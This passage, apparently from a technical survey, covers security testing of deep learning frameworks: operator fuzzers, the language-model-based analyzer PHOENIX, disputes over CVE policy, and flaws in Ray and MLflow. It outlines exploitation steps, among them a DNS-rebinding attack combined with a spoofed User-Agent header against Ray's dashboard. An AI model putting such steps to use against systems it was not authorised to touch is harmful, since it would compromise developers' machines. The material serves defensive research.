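The 104 crashes in the first three rows can stop the program but don't directly let an attacker read or change chosen memory. Only five crashes are known to involve invalid memory writes. TensorFlow's 56 failed checks reflect a difference in coding style, since its code deliberately aborts the process when a sanity check fails unexpectedly and PyTorch's does not. Even so, 22 of the 39 CVEs are for such aborts.

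### Comparing equivalent operators

TensorScope, built by Deng, Meng and colleagues, checks one framework's results against another's, so it can catch wrong numbers as well as crashes. Developers often convert models between frameworks using converters, each of which contains a dictionary that matches operators with their equivalents. TensorScope read these dictionaries in eight converters and obtained equivalents for 1,658 operators and related functions in six frameworks: TensorFlow, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime, MindSpore, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. One operator sometimes corresponds to several. For example, TensorFlow's operator for adjusting image contrast becomes a combination of four simpler ONNX operators.

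The tool then collects the rules for each argument from the frameworks' machine-readable operator descriptions and the checks in their source code, and compares the two frameworks' rules. For a running sum, the extracted rules allowed one to four dimensions in PyTorch and any positive number in TensorFlow, so they overlap from one to four and differ above four. Inputs in the shared range pass both frameworks' checks and test the arithmetic. Those in the range where the rules differ are likely to expose a limit that one framework fails to enforce. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, generates both kinds of input.

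When an operator rejects an input, TensorScope uses the error message to repair the input. The message may show, for example, that the operator expected a different number type. If coverage stops growing, the tool widens the range of values and adds special ones such as zero, empty tensors and extremes. It counts a result as inconsistent if the two frameworks' outputs differ by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.0001.

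The team measured what these last two techniques contribute in six-hour runs on 880 TensorFlow and PyTorch functions. With neither, TensorScope found 20 bugs. Repairing inputs from error messages alone let it execute about 23,000 more lines of code, but it found only 25 bugs. Widening the ranges alone added fewer than 5,000 lines, but it found 38 bugs. With both, it found 43. Coverage was therefore a poor guide to where the bugs were, probably because many of them are in code that ordinary inputs already run and appear only at unusual values.

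In 72 hours, TensorScope found 257 bugs, 230 of them new, and developers had resolved 188 by publication. Of the 257, 177 were crashes and 80 were inconsistencies. MindSpore had 100 of the crashes, PyTorch 28 and TensorFlow 26, while TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime had none. Missing checks caused 158 of the bugs, which is consistent with the 2023 survey of vulnerability fixes in TensorFlow and PyTorch. In a separate five-hour comparison on 800 functions, TensorScope found 45 bugs, DocTer 33, FreeFuzz 32 and Atheris 11. FreeFuzz takes operator calls from open-source code and varies them.

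An inconsistency can do harm without causing a memory error. The converter tf2onnx changed 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers in some operators. After conversion, the accuracy of the image classifier MobileNet fell from 72.3% to 68.8% on a standard set of 50,000 photographs. Someone who knew about the bug could pick images that the original model classified correctly and the converted one got wrong. The experiment does not show that an attacker could choose which wrong answer the model gives.

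Eight of TensorScope's findings received CVE numbers. Five are missing checks in TensorFlow operators. The other three, in PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, involve text that the framework passed to Python's `eval` function, which runs it as code. The `eval` flaws have severity scores of 9.8, compared with 7.5 for the operator flaws.

### Language models as test writers

The tools described so far mostly test one operator at a time, or a short equivalent of it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduces TitanFuzz, a tool designed to generate programs that chain operators together. It relies on code models that have seen many PyTorch and TensorFlow programs in training and so have learned the rules for legal calls without anyone extracting them.

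TitanFuzz uses OpenAI's Codex to write its first programs. It prompts Codex to import the library, create input data and call a given operator, and collects 25 responses for each operator. It then blanks out part of a program, such as the arguments or the lines before or after the call, and a second model, InCoder, fills the gap. TitanFuzz scores each valid program as D + U − R. D is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another, U is the number of different library functions, and R is the number of calls repeated with the same inputs. A program that creates a random tensor, takes its logarithm and passes the result to a matrix exponential has D = 2, U = 3 and R = 0, for a score of 5. TitanFuzz is more likely to use higher-scoring programs as the basis for new ones.

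TitanFuzz also learns which kinds of blank work best for each operator. For each kind, it keeps a count S of valid new programs and a count F of failures, both starting at 1. Before each change, it draws a random number from the Beta(S, F) distribution for every kind and uses the kind with the highest number. It therefore uses successful kinds most often but still tries the others occasionally.

Finally, TitanFuzz runs every program on a CPU and on a GPU and compares all intermediate values. This exposed a PyTorch bug in the chain just described. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and the matrix exponential should have passed that undefined value on, but on the GPU it did not. The error did not occur if the tester supplied the intermediate tensor directly, so a fuzzer that tested the two operators separately would not have found it. TitanFuzz found 65 bugs, and developers confirmed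 41 of them as new. A later tool, FuzzGPT, prompts models to write deliberately unusual programs. According to *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023), it found 76 bugs, 49 of them confirmed as new, and 11 of those were high-priority bugs or security vulnerabilities.

Compilers merge or rewrite operators to make a model run faster, but programs that resemble human-written code rarely trigger their more obscure optimizations. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, applies one optimization only if a program swaps the last two dimensions of a tensor with more than two dimensions, then passes the result to a linear layer. *WhiteFox* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to read the source code of each optimization and describe, in a mixture of English and simplified code, what a program must contain to trigger it. A cheaper model, StarCoder, wrote test programs from the description.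 Programs that triggered the optimization could then be given to StarCoder as examples for the next round.

WhiteFox triggered 41 of the 61 optimizations in PyTorch's Inductor compiler, while TitanFuzz triggered 4 despite running more than eight times as many tests. On TensorFlow's XLA compiler, TitanFuzz triggered 22 and WhiteFox 20, perhaps because the WhiteFox team had left out XLA's longest optimizations, which did not fit in the model's context. In a smaller test on Inductor, StarCoder triggered 39 optimizations when it worked from written descriptions of them and 32 when it worked from their source code.

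The tool found 101 bugs in three compilers, 92 of them new, and developers fixed 70. In 48 cases a valid program failed to compile with optimization on, and in 37 the optimized program gave a different result from the unoptimized one. The team counts only 11 of the bugs as possible vulnerabilities: 6 crashes and 5 out-of-bounds reads. The reads occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs that PyTorch or TensorFlow would have rejected without optimization.

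### Operator fuzzers of 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) suggests that coverage feedback is useful, whereas IvySyn's results suggested that it adds little once a fuzzer knows the argument types. Its tool, FlashFuzz, automatically creates a fuzz target for each operator and uses coverage to guide the search. FlashFuzz reached roughly two to three times the coverage of TitanFuzz, PathFinder and ACETest (which derives argument rules from operators' source code). It found 11 to 18 more crashes than each of them on TensorFlow and 5 to 17 more on PyTorch. When run for eight hours on each function in the latest versions, it found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed 8 of the 42.

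The two findings may be compatible. FlashFuzz combines coverage with targets that build valid arguments, and its longer campaign spent 24 times as long on each function as IvySyn's comparison did. The FlashFuzz evaluation did not include IvySyn, so it is unclear which would find more in the same time.

The method in *May the Feedback Be with You!* gives a language model the coverage data, bug reports and error logs from earlier tests. TitanFuzz learned which changes produced valid programs, but it never used coverage to decide what to try next.

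Other recent tools look for bugs that produce no crash. *GPU-Fuzz* looks for memory errors on graphics processors, where AddressSanitizer had not helped IvySyn. It found 13 bugs, several of which developers had acknowledged when the paper appeared. TransFuzz, described in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), uses a language model to extract the pattern behind a known bug, then finds other functions that do a similar job and writes tests for the same mistake in them. It found 31 silent bugs, more than half of which involved several functions working together. Few of the 31 look like security problems. In 14, a feature did not work as expected, and in 7, the only fault was a wrong message.

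Language models are now also used to write some of the argument rules. Centaur, the tool in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), uses language models to learn the rules and a constraint solver to generate inputs that obey them. It found new bugs in both frameworks and produced a larger share of valid inputs than earlier fuzzers. VistaFuzz extracts the rules from documentation. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) applies it to twelve Python libraries with the same prompts and test oracles, whereas DocTer needed hand-annotated documentation to cover two libraries.

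The static analyzer that Yang and colleagues describe in *Rise From The Ashes* found 30 bugs that the fuzzers it was compared with had missed.

### When an operator crash is a security flaw

Under TensorFlow's policy, memory corruption in an operator is a security issue only if a benign, production-grade model exposes it. This is because an attacker who can run Python on a machine can already delete its files, so crashing an operator gains them nothing. The same is true of an attacker whose model the victim has agreed to run, since TensorFlow and PyTorch both treat models as programs.

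Researchers have described three ways in which an outsider could supply the arguments.

Feng and colleagues compare collections of models to app stores. A malicious developer could publish a model that attacks its users even when they give it normal inputs. AIModel-Mutator turned 66 CVEs into models, which shows that models can carry these bugs, but Feng and colleagues consider the threat an open question. An attacker doesn't need an operator bug if the model file can already run code. The bug would matter more to a service that rejects uploaded models with dangerous operations, because a convolution with a strange shape would look harmless.

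Christou and colleagues give IBM's Watson Discovery as an example of an application that uses TensorFlow internally. IBM's security bulletins describe TensorFlow memory errors as flaws that an attacker could exploit "by sending a specially-crafted request". This shows that IBM took the flaws seriously, but IvySyn does not test whether a request to Watson could deliver the necessary arguments to a particular operator. The Python programs it writes also call the lowest Python layer directly, bypassing any checks in the functions that developers normally use.

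The Convolution3DTranspose crash comes closest to meeting TensorFlow's requirement, because the model is harmless and the attacker controls only the input. Many inference servers let clients choose the shape of their inputs, so a zero-sized dimension could plausibly arrive over a network. The bug causes a denial of service, not memory corruption, and a server that checks shapes before running the model would prevent it.

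Some researchers share the maintainers' doubts. Deng and colleagues, who built TensorScope, write that frameworks generally shield their operators from direct use by outsiders, so an attacker would usually have to craft a model. They also describe a TensorFlow operator that gave different gradients on a CPU and a GPU. The developer who answered the report considered this reasonable because the caller had passed a value that could not have come from the corresponding earlier computation. PyTorch's developers similarly declined to fix one bug that WhiteFox found, calling the input invalid even though the compiler had accepted it and returned a different result.

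The policy's test is sensible for deciding what deserves an urgent security release, but it is hard to apply to individual bugs. Whether a benign model exposes an operator depends on all the models people have deployed, which neither the maintainers nor the people running the fuzzer can see. Adding the missing check is usually much easier than finding out, and developers have often fixed such bugs whether or not they called them vulnerabilities.

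### What the dispute does to CVE counts

TensorFlow's totals depend heavily on how the project classified these crashes. One Cybersecurity Help notice, *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (May 13, 2021), covers 108 vulnerabilities, about half of the increase that Lai and colleagues recorded for the whole year. Christou and colleagues count more than 280 TensorFlow CVEs for memory-safety problems in 2021 and 2022. *ConFL* (2023), a paper on another operator fuzzer, puts the total for all kinds of flaw at 432 by mid-2023.

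TensorScope's results allow a fairer comparison, since one team tested all the frameworks with one tool.

| Framework | Crashes found | CVEs for operator flaws |
|---|---|---|
| MindSpore | 100 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 28 | 0 |
| TensorFlow | 26 | 5 |
| PaddlePaddle | 23 | 0 |

PyTorch had slightly more crashes than TensorFlow, but none of them received a CVE. TensorFlow's developers may simply have been the most willing to publish CVEs, which would make it look like the least safe of the four frameworks if judged by CVE records alone.

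The records have since become scarce for TensorFlow too. In August 2026, GitLab's list of TensorFlow advisories had no heading later than 2024, although FlashFuzz reported 22 new bugs in the framework in 2025. The stricter policy is a likely reason, but a lag in GitLab's database could also contribute.

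## Static analysis of PyTorch across Python, C++ and CUDA

Static analysis can search source code for a missing check without generating an input that makes the program fail. This is difficult in PyTorch because the rule an operator depends on and the code that breaks it are often in different languages. As with other operator flaws, the developer usually controls an operator's arguments.

### The EmbeddingBag bug

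EmbeddingBag takes a tensor of row numbers, looks up a stored vector for each and combines the vectors in groups called bags. If the tensor is two-dimensional, each of its rows is one bag. If it is one-dimensional, a second argument, `offsets`, marks where each bag begins. With row numbers [4, 7, 7, 2, 9] and offsets [0, 3], the first bag is (4, 7, 7) and the second is (2, 9).

The Python interface requires the input to have one or two dimensions. If the input has one, `offsets` must also have one. The C++ code relied on these requirements without enforcing them, and in 2023 a user reported that a direct call to the native operator crashed silently. The remedy is to repeat the dimension checks in C++.

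Bandit, a pattern matcher, covers only the Python code, where the rule is correct. Clang Static Analyzer covers C++ and CUDA, but the C++ code did not contain the rule, so the analyzer had nothing to check the code against. Running both tools doesn't help because they don't share their findings.

EmbeddingBag has needed several such repairs. PyTorch's *fix segfault for EmbeddingBag on CPU slow path when include_last_offset is true* describes a call with 55 row numbers in which the last offset should have been 55 but was 53. A computed position then fell outside the output, causing an invalid read and a crash. Another fix, soulitzer's *Add check that embedding_bag's weight is 2D*, checks that the table of stored vectors has two dimensions.

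Checks can also differ between C++ and CUDA. Red Hat's *torch.nn.NLLLoss has inconsistent error handling* concerns a loss function used to train classifiers. When the input is an empty tensor of 32-bit numbers and the weights are 16-bit, the CPU version reports an error, but the CUDA version skips the type check and returns "not a number".

### What general-purpose analyzers lack

In *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested five static tools, which missed nearly all of 410 known flaws, and examined why. Clang's analyzer produced 270 warnings, 254 of them on TensorFlow, but none matched a known flaw. A warning counted as correct only if it matched a flaw that developers had fixed, so a few of the 270 could be real flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

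Many of the misses happened because the analyzers lacked information about the library. For example, TensorFlow's PNG decoder leaked memory when an image was malformed. The function used a TensorFlow macro that returns immediately if a condition fails, and the early return skipped the line that freed the decoder's buffers. To find this leak, an analyzer needs two pieces of information that Cppcheck lacked: that the macro can end the function, and that `png::CommonFreeDecode` releases memory.

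Other flaws don't fit the patterns that static analyzers look for. In one TensorFlow stack overflow, each function object in a computation graph owned edges, and each edge owned another function object. Deleting the first object recursively deleted the rest, which exhausted the stack if the graph was deep enough. Cppcheck looks for stack and buffer overflows in array accesses and risky C functions, neither of which this bug involved.

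### Semgrep rules for machine learning code

One remedy is to write the missing knowledge as rules. Semgrep is a static analysis tool that searches for code matching a pattern, which is written as a code fragment with placeholders. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep*, an October 2022 post by the security company Trail of Bits, introduces 11 rules for Python programs that use machine learning libraries. Five warn about functions that can run arbitrary code, four because they use pickle. A sixth concerns an XML parser in pandas. The other five mostly address correctness and speed.

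One of the pickle rules reports every call to any of four functions in PyTorch's distributed package, including `broadcast_object_list`, which sends Python objects to every process in a group. The function pickles the objects before sending them, though its name doesn't suggest this, so a malicious process could run code on the others.

Another Semgrep rule concerns `numpy.load`, which accepted pickles by default in versions up to 1.16.0. NumPy's developers changed the default after CVE-2019-6446, and callers now have to set `allow_pickle` to load pickles. The rule matches `True` and any positive whole number, which Python also treats as true. It would probably miss a call that takes the setting from a variable.

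The correctness rules can catch mistakes that are hard to notice. One flags NumPy's random integer function inside a PyTorch dataset, because worker processes that load training images in parallel may all inherit the same state of NumPy's random number generator. They would then apply identical "random" changes to their images, and the model would train on less varied data than its developers intended.

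Trail of Bits' *semgrep-rules* are quick to run, and the company still offered the collection in August 2026 for automatic checks on new code. But each rule covers a mistake that somebody already understood. A match on `broadcast_object_list` also does little to establish the risk, which depends on who can join the cluster.

Patterns within one language can still point to serious flaws. Python removes `assert` statements when it runs in optimized mode. Before version 0.22.0, the inference server vLLM relied on an `assert` for a security check while loading part of a model. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an attacker could run code on a server running Python in optimized mode by publishing a malicious model. Bandit's standard rule against `assert` would flag such a line, but it would also flag every harmless `assert`.

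TensorFlow had a similar flaw in C++. Its function `MatchingDim` was supposed to return a size shared by two tensors, but it compared the sizes with a macro that works only in debug builds. In a release build it returned the first tensor's size even if the second tensor's size was different, which could cause a buffer overflow. The fix was to return the smaller size. Infer, which tracks the possible range of each array index, missed this flaw in the 2023 experiment. A simple static rule did lead to the discovery of a reported flaw in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server.

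### How PHOENIX works

PyTorch has thousands of functions, so writing rules for all of them by hand would take enormous effort. PHOENIX, the tool that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Rise From The Ashes* in July 2026, uses a language model instead. The team ran it on a nightly build of PyTorch with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It has four stages, each with its own prompt:

1. **Summarizing known mistakes.** PHOENIX starts from 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 entries from the 2025 CWE list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The model describes what triggers each bug, which constraint it breaks and what kind of code it involves. A past fix concerns one function, so the model generalizes it. A CWE entry applies to all software, so the model narrows it to deep learning frameworks.
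2. **Finding relevant code.** From the summary and the original fix or CWE entry, the model names one identifier to look up, such as a function or a CUDA kernel. A search of the repository retrieves the matching functions. If it finds none, the model can propose another name, and after three failures PHOENIX abandons the attempt.
3. **Recording transfers.** The model describes how information about a tensor moves through the retrieved code, for example from a Python argument to an index in a CUDA kernel. It writes each transfer as a five-part tuple.
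4. **Checking constraints.** The model examines whether each constraint still holds at the receiving end. It then either reports a bug, with the symptom and a suggested fix, or answers "No bug".

PHOENIX processes each of the 56 starting items ten times, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

The tuples represent code from all three languages in one notation. They record only the transfers relevant to a suspected bug, so they are much shorter than a full translation of the program. Besides shape and element type, they can hold facts such as a buffer's capacity or whether a pointer has passed a null check.

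### A capacity check without parentheses

One bug PHOENIX found was in PyTorch's symmetric memory, a feature for programs that run on several graphics processors. Each process allocates a block of the same size, and the processes can access one another's blocks directly. Part of each block is a signal pad, which Debian's copy of the PyTorch header *SymmetricMemory.hpp* describes as a region for synchronization. Processes write signals there to tell one another when they are ready. The pad is divided into numbered channels so that separate exchanges don't interfere.

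Yang and colleagues describe this bug in prose. In their notation, the tuple would look roughly like this:

| Part | Meaning | Value for this bug |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the information comes from: language, object, property | `CPP.signal_pad.size` |
| Destination | Where the information goes | `CUDA.check_channel.num_channels` |
| Transfer type | One of nine kinds, such as data, dispatch, guard or allocation | `allocation` |
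| Constraints | What must hold after the transfer | `capacity = signal_pad_size / (sizeof(uint32_t) * world_size)` |
| Code context | File names with the retrieved code | `CUDASymmetricMemory.cu`, with the functions that check and use a channel |

Here `world_size` is the number of processes, and `sizeof(uint32_t)` is the size of one slot, 4 bytes. In the constraint, the number of channels is the size of the pad divided by the space each channel needs. The actual code, `signal_pad_size / sizeof(uint32_t) * world_size`, lacked the parentheses. C++ evaluates division and multiplication from left to right, so this code divides the pad size by 4 and then multiplies by the number of processes.

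Debian's *CUDASymmetricMemory.cu*, from PyTorch 2.6.0, contains the unfixed check and a pad of 2,048 bytes. With eight processes, the arithmetic is as follows:

- The pad has 2,048 / 4 = 512 slots, numbered 0 to 511.
- Each channel needs one slot per process, so there is room for 512 / 8 = 64 channels, numbered 0 to 63.
- The faulty check computes 512 × 8 = 4,096 and accepts channels 0 to 4,095.
- The kernel finds a slot by computing `world_size * channel + rank`, where `rank` is the number of a process. Process 7 on channel 63 gets slot 511, the last one. Process 0 on channel 64 gets slot 512, just past the end.
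- On channel 4,095, process 7 gets slot 32,767. That is nearly 128 KiB from the start of a 2 KiB pad.

The limit is too high by a factor of the square of the number of processes. With a single process, both formulas give 512, so a test on one GPU would not reveal the mistake.

A fuzzer would need several processes that share GPU memory, and it might still miss the bug. PyTorch puts the signal pad after the data in each block and rounds up the size of the whole block to suit the GPU driver. A signal written outside the pad can therefore land in unused space without causing a crash. Clang Static Analyzer would not report the bug either, because the expression is valid C++ and is wrong only because of the pad's intended layout.

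The team's patch added the parentheses. The bug is a real memory-safety flaw, but to exploit it, an outsider would need to choose the channel number, which normally comes from the program itself.

### The comparison with Bandit and Clang Static Analyzer

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 | 5 (13.9%) |
| Bandit | 172 | 1 | 171 (99.4%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 218 | 0 | 218 (100%) |

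Bandit often flagged code that builds commands or handles configuration, which can be dangerous in a web application but is mostly harmless inside PyTorch. Clang's analyzer warned about memory errors on paths that PyTorch's rules make unreachable. The analyzer also failed on the 410 known flaws.

The difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the tools did not examine the same code. The two conventional analyzers scanned all the code in the languages they support. PHOENIX examined only the functions that its searches retrieved, in at most 560 runs (56 items, ten times each), so it can't replace the analyzers for someone who needs to check every line of a framework. PHOENIX also uses a language model and the analyzers don't, so part of its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 and not from its design.

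The team's own members judged whether each alarm was correct. PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs. If only those count, 72% of the alarms were correct, which is still a far higher share than for the other two tools.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of PHOENIX one at a time.

| Version | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36 | 31 | 5 (13.9%) |
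| Without CWE entries | 11 | 8 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Without past PyTorch fixes | 25 | 23 | 2 (8.0%) |
| Without summaries | 30 | 27 | 3 (10.0%) |
| Without retrieved code | 43 | 17 | 26 (60.5%) |

Retrieving real code made the biggest difference to accuracy. Without it, false alarms rose from 5 to 26 and the number of real bugs found fell by almost half. The model had to write tuples from the bug description alone, and it could produce plausible but nonexistent transfers between places in PyTorch.

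More surprisingly, the 16 general CWE entries were more productive than the 40 PyTorch fixes. The version with only the CWE entries found 23 bugs, and the version with only the fixes found 8. These add up to exactly 31, and the two versions' false alarms add up to exactly 5, so each alarm seems to have come from only one source. Perhaps PyTorch's developers had already searched for repeats of the mistakes they fixed, while nobody had checked the code against the CWE list.

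The version without summaries found four fewer bugs. This difference could be due to chance, because it is small and the paper gives no range over repeated experiments. No version kept the retrieved code but dropped the five-part tuples. The experiment therefore shows that a language model needs to be given the actual code, but not that the tuples work better than asking the model to review that code directly.

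### The overlap with fuzzing

The team also ran TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, the two fuzzers that use language models to write test programs, after replacing their original models with GPT-5.4. TitanFuzz found 12 bugs and WhiteFox found 15, including seven that both found, for a total of 20 different bugs. Only one of these was among the 31 that PHOENIX found, so the three tools found 50 different bugs altogether.

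Most of the bugs the fuzzers found were missing or misplaced checks and errors in formulas or number formats, which tend to cause crashes or wrong results. PHOENIX found a wider variety, including faulty validation logic, mishandled resources and pointers, unsafe command construction, misleading diagnostic information and inefficient algorithms. A fuzzer with the usual test oracles would not detect a slow algorithm or an error message with the wrong details.

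The tools also searched different parts of PyTorch. WhiteFox tests the compiler, and TitanFuzz tests operators through Python. Of PHOENIX's 31 bugs, 13 were outside hardware-specific code, and at least some of those were probably in code that neither fuzzer exercises. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that static analysis and fuzzing would find different bugs in the same code. It also can't be used to estimate how many bugs PyTorch contains. The standard formula gives 31 × 20 / 1 = 620, but it assumes independent samples, which these were not, and one more shared bug would halve the estimate.

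PHOENIX found 5% of the bugs that the fuzzers found and missed 19, which is the best available evidence of how much it overlooks. A "No bug" answer, or the lack of a report about a function, is therefore very weak evidence that the code is sound. A project with the resources to run both PHOENIX and fuzzers would have good reason to do so.

### How many of the 31 are security flaws

The bugs that Yang and colleagues reported were spread over several parts of PyTorch. MPS is its code for Apple's graphics processors.

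| Part of PyTorch | Fix merged | Confirmed, no fix merged | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for no particular hardware | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| CPU | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| CUDA | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| MPS | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All parts | 20 | 6 | 5 |

The team wrote the 20 merged fixes. It did not report how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit. Many probably have little to do with security, since the causes include inefficient algorithms and misleading diagnostics, which rarely help an attacker. The count of 31 bugs is therefore not comparable with vulnerability counts such as IvySyn's.

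One of the CPU bugs was in the training code for three-dimensional average pooling, which shrinks a volume such as a medical scan by averaging neighboring values. The code has to find where each sample's gradients begin in memory. For an output with depth 4, height 8, width 8 and 16 channels, each sample occupies 4 × 8 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 values. The code left out the depth and moved forward by only 1,024 values, so for the second sample it read some of the first sample's gradients. The error occurred only in the channels-last memory layout. It caused no crash, because the addresses were too low rather than too high, but the model trained on wrong gradients. A differential fuzzer that compared results across memory layouts could also have caught it.

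An MPS bug was closer to a conventional memory error. A function that reports errors from the graphics processor referred to the first message in a list before checking that the list existed and wasn't empty. The fix moved that reference below the checks. PHOENIX found the bug on a machine with NVIDIA cards, whereas a fuzzer would have needed Apple hardware.

PHOENIX's results so far and the 40 example fixes all come from PyTorch. The CWE entries should carry over to other frameworks more easily. TensorFlow would be an informative next test because researchers have already fuzzed its operators heavily.

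### AI agents as finders of framework flaws

PHOENIX is also one of the few documented cases from 2026 of AI agents finding new flaws in a framework's own code. Each of its agents performs one fixed step. Dong and colleagues gave their agents the broader task of searching AI infrastructure for variants of published flaws, but those agents covered many projects and examined each framework's internals less closely.

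AI agents now report flaws in much larger numbers across open-source software. By November 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, most or all of them found by its Claude models. To its knowledge, developers had patched 629, about one in eight. An earlier review by the security firm VulnCheck noted that only 1,596 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities had reached maintainers. Anthropic says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds.

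PyTorch's maintainers merged fixes for 20 of the 31 bugs PHOENIX found, or 65%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the projects and waiting times differ, but the PHOENIX team made the maintainers' job easier by sending patches. Many of the fixes were also tiny, such as adding a pair of parentheses or a missing factor in a multiplication. A low rate of false alarms also saves maintainers work, whereas checking all 172 of Bandit's alarms would have turned up only one bug.

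## Ray and MLflow in the training cluster and the model registry

Ray and MLflow are Python programs that work alongside a framework such as PyTorch. Ray spreads jobs over many machines, so a team might use it to train forty versions of a model at once and keep the best one. MLflow records the settings and results of each run and stores the finished models in a registry, from which other programs load them. People control both programs through web interfaces. The flaws that attackers have exploited are in these interfaces, so the attacker's input is an HTTP request rather than an image or a tensor.

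Ray and MLflow are attractive targets even when they work properly. According to Ray's security guide, anyone who can reach Ray's service ports can run code on the cluster, and Ray doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of malware. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other. An MLflow server in a cloud usually holds credentials for the storage where the models are kept. Someone who steals these credentials may be able to replace a model with one that attacks everyone who loads it, since many model formats can run code when loaded.

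### How a web page could reach Ray

Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where its dashboard accepts jobs on port 8265 from programs on the same machine. A job can be any shell command. Browsers run scripts from every page they open, so a web page could try to submit a job. Ray's developers therefore made the dashboard reject job submissions from browsers. It recognized browsers by checking whether the request's User-Agent header, in which a program identifies itself, started with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers.

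The check was effective only if a script on a web page could not change this header. A comment in the code, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), called the heuristic "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass". But the web standard for such requests lets scripts set the header, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. A bug in Chrome prevents this, so the attack failed there.

A browser's same-origin policy should still have protected Ray. An origin is the protocol, host name and port that a page came from, and the policy stops a script from sending this kind of request to another origin without that server's permission. DNS rebinding gets around the policy by changing which machine a host name refers to:

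1. The developer opens a page, or sees an advertisement, from a host name that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker changes the name's DNS record so that it points to the developer's own machine.
3. The script on the page sends a request to the same host name. The browser compares names, not network addresses, so it allows the request and delivers it to Ray.

Changing the User-Agent header let the request pass Ray's check, and the job ran. The attack could also use the developer's browser to reach Ray on other machines in a company's private network.

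A researcher at the security company Oligo had suggested the header bypass, and another researcher, then at Socket, added DNS rebinding and reported the flaw. It became CVE-2025-62593 on November 26, 2025, and MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Ray 2.52.0, released the same day, replaced the header check with controls based on the browser's origin, according to Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), a post from Ray's developer, Anyscale. Checking the origin is safer because DNS rebinding changes the address behind a host name but not the name, so the browser still reports the attacker's host name, in headers that a script can't alter. MLflow versions up to 3.4.0 had a similar flaw because they did not check the Origin header, according to MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Vulnerability in mlflow/mlflow* (2026).

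Attackers were using the Ray flaw by the following summer. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that federal agencies had until August 20 to patch Ray or stop running it. The fix had been available for nearly nine months, but old versions of Ray can remain in places that nobody routinely updates. Saglam advises users to check for them in lockfiles (lists of exact package versions), container images and long-lived notebook environments.

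### The dispute over unauthenticated jobs

The browser flaw was so dangerous because Ray ran jobs without requiring a password, which had been controversial since 2023. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported that Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 lacked authentication, allowed server-side request forgery, and failed to validate input. Anyscale fixed the last two problems but not the missing authentication, which is now tracked as CVE-2023-48022.

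Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the lack of authentication is not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray's purpose is to run code remotely, so a user who can reach the dashboard is already meant to be able to run code, and a bug that also allows it gives them nothing new. The security boundary is the network around the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a password would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect that boundary, but it promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defense. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the record as disputed.

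The argument resembles TensorFlow's and PyTorch's policies for distributed training, and it holds if the network is closed, but many networks were not. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* describes a first wave of attacks, which Oligo made public in March 2024. The attackers stole information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (November 2025) reported a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. They put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims is certainly lower, because some of these servers are decoys set up by security researchers and an exposed server hasn't necessarily been broken into.

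CVE-2025-62593 poses a different problem for Anyscale's argument, because it affected developers who had kept Ray off the internet. A laptop that accepts connections only from itself seems to satisfy the rule about trusted networks, but outside websites can still send requests to Ray through the laptop's browser. Anyscale accepted that this was a vulnerability and fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the job interface.

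Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, explains that all parts of a cluster share one secret token and drop any request without it. This would also stop DNS rebinding, because the dashboard keeps the token in a cookie, which the browser sends only to the host name that set it. A request made under the attacker's host name would therefore arrive without the token.

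This protection was off by default in version 2.52.0. The security firm VulnCheck issued a separate CVE for that default, then withdrew it within a week. According to NVD (2025), the CVE Program had decided that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the new record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The older record remained in place, although the vendor disputes it for much the same reason.

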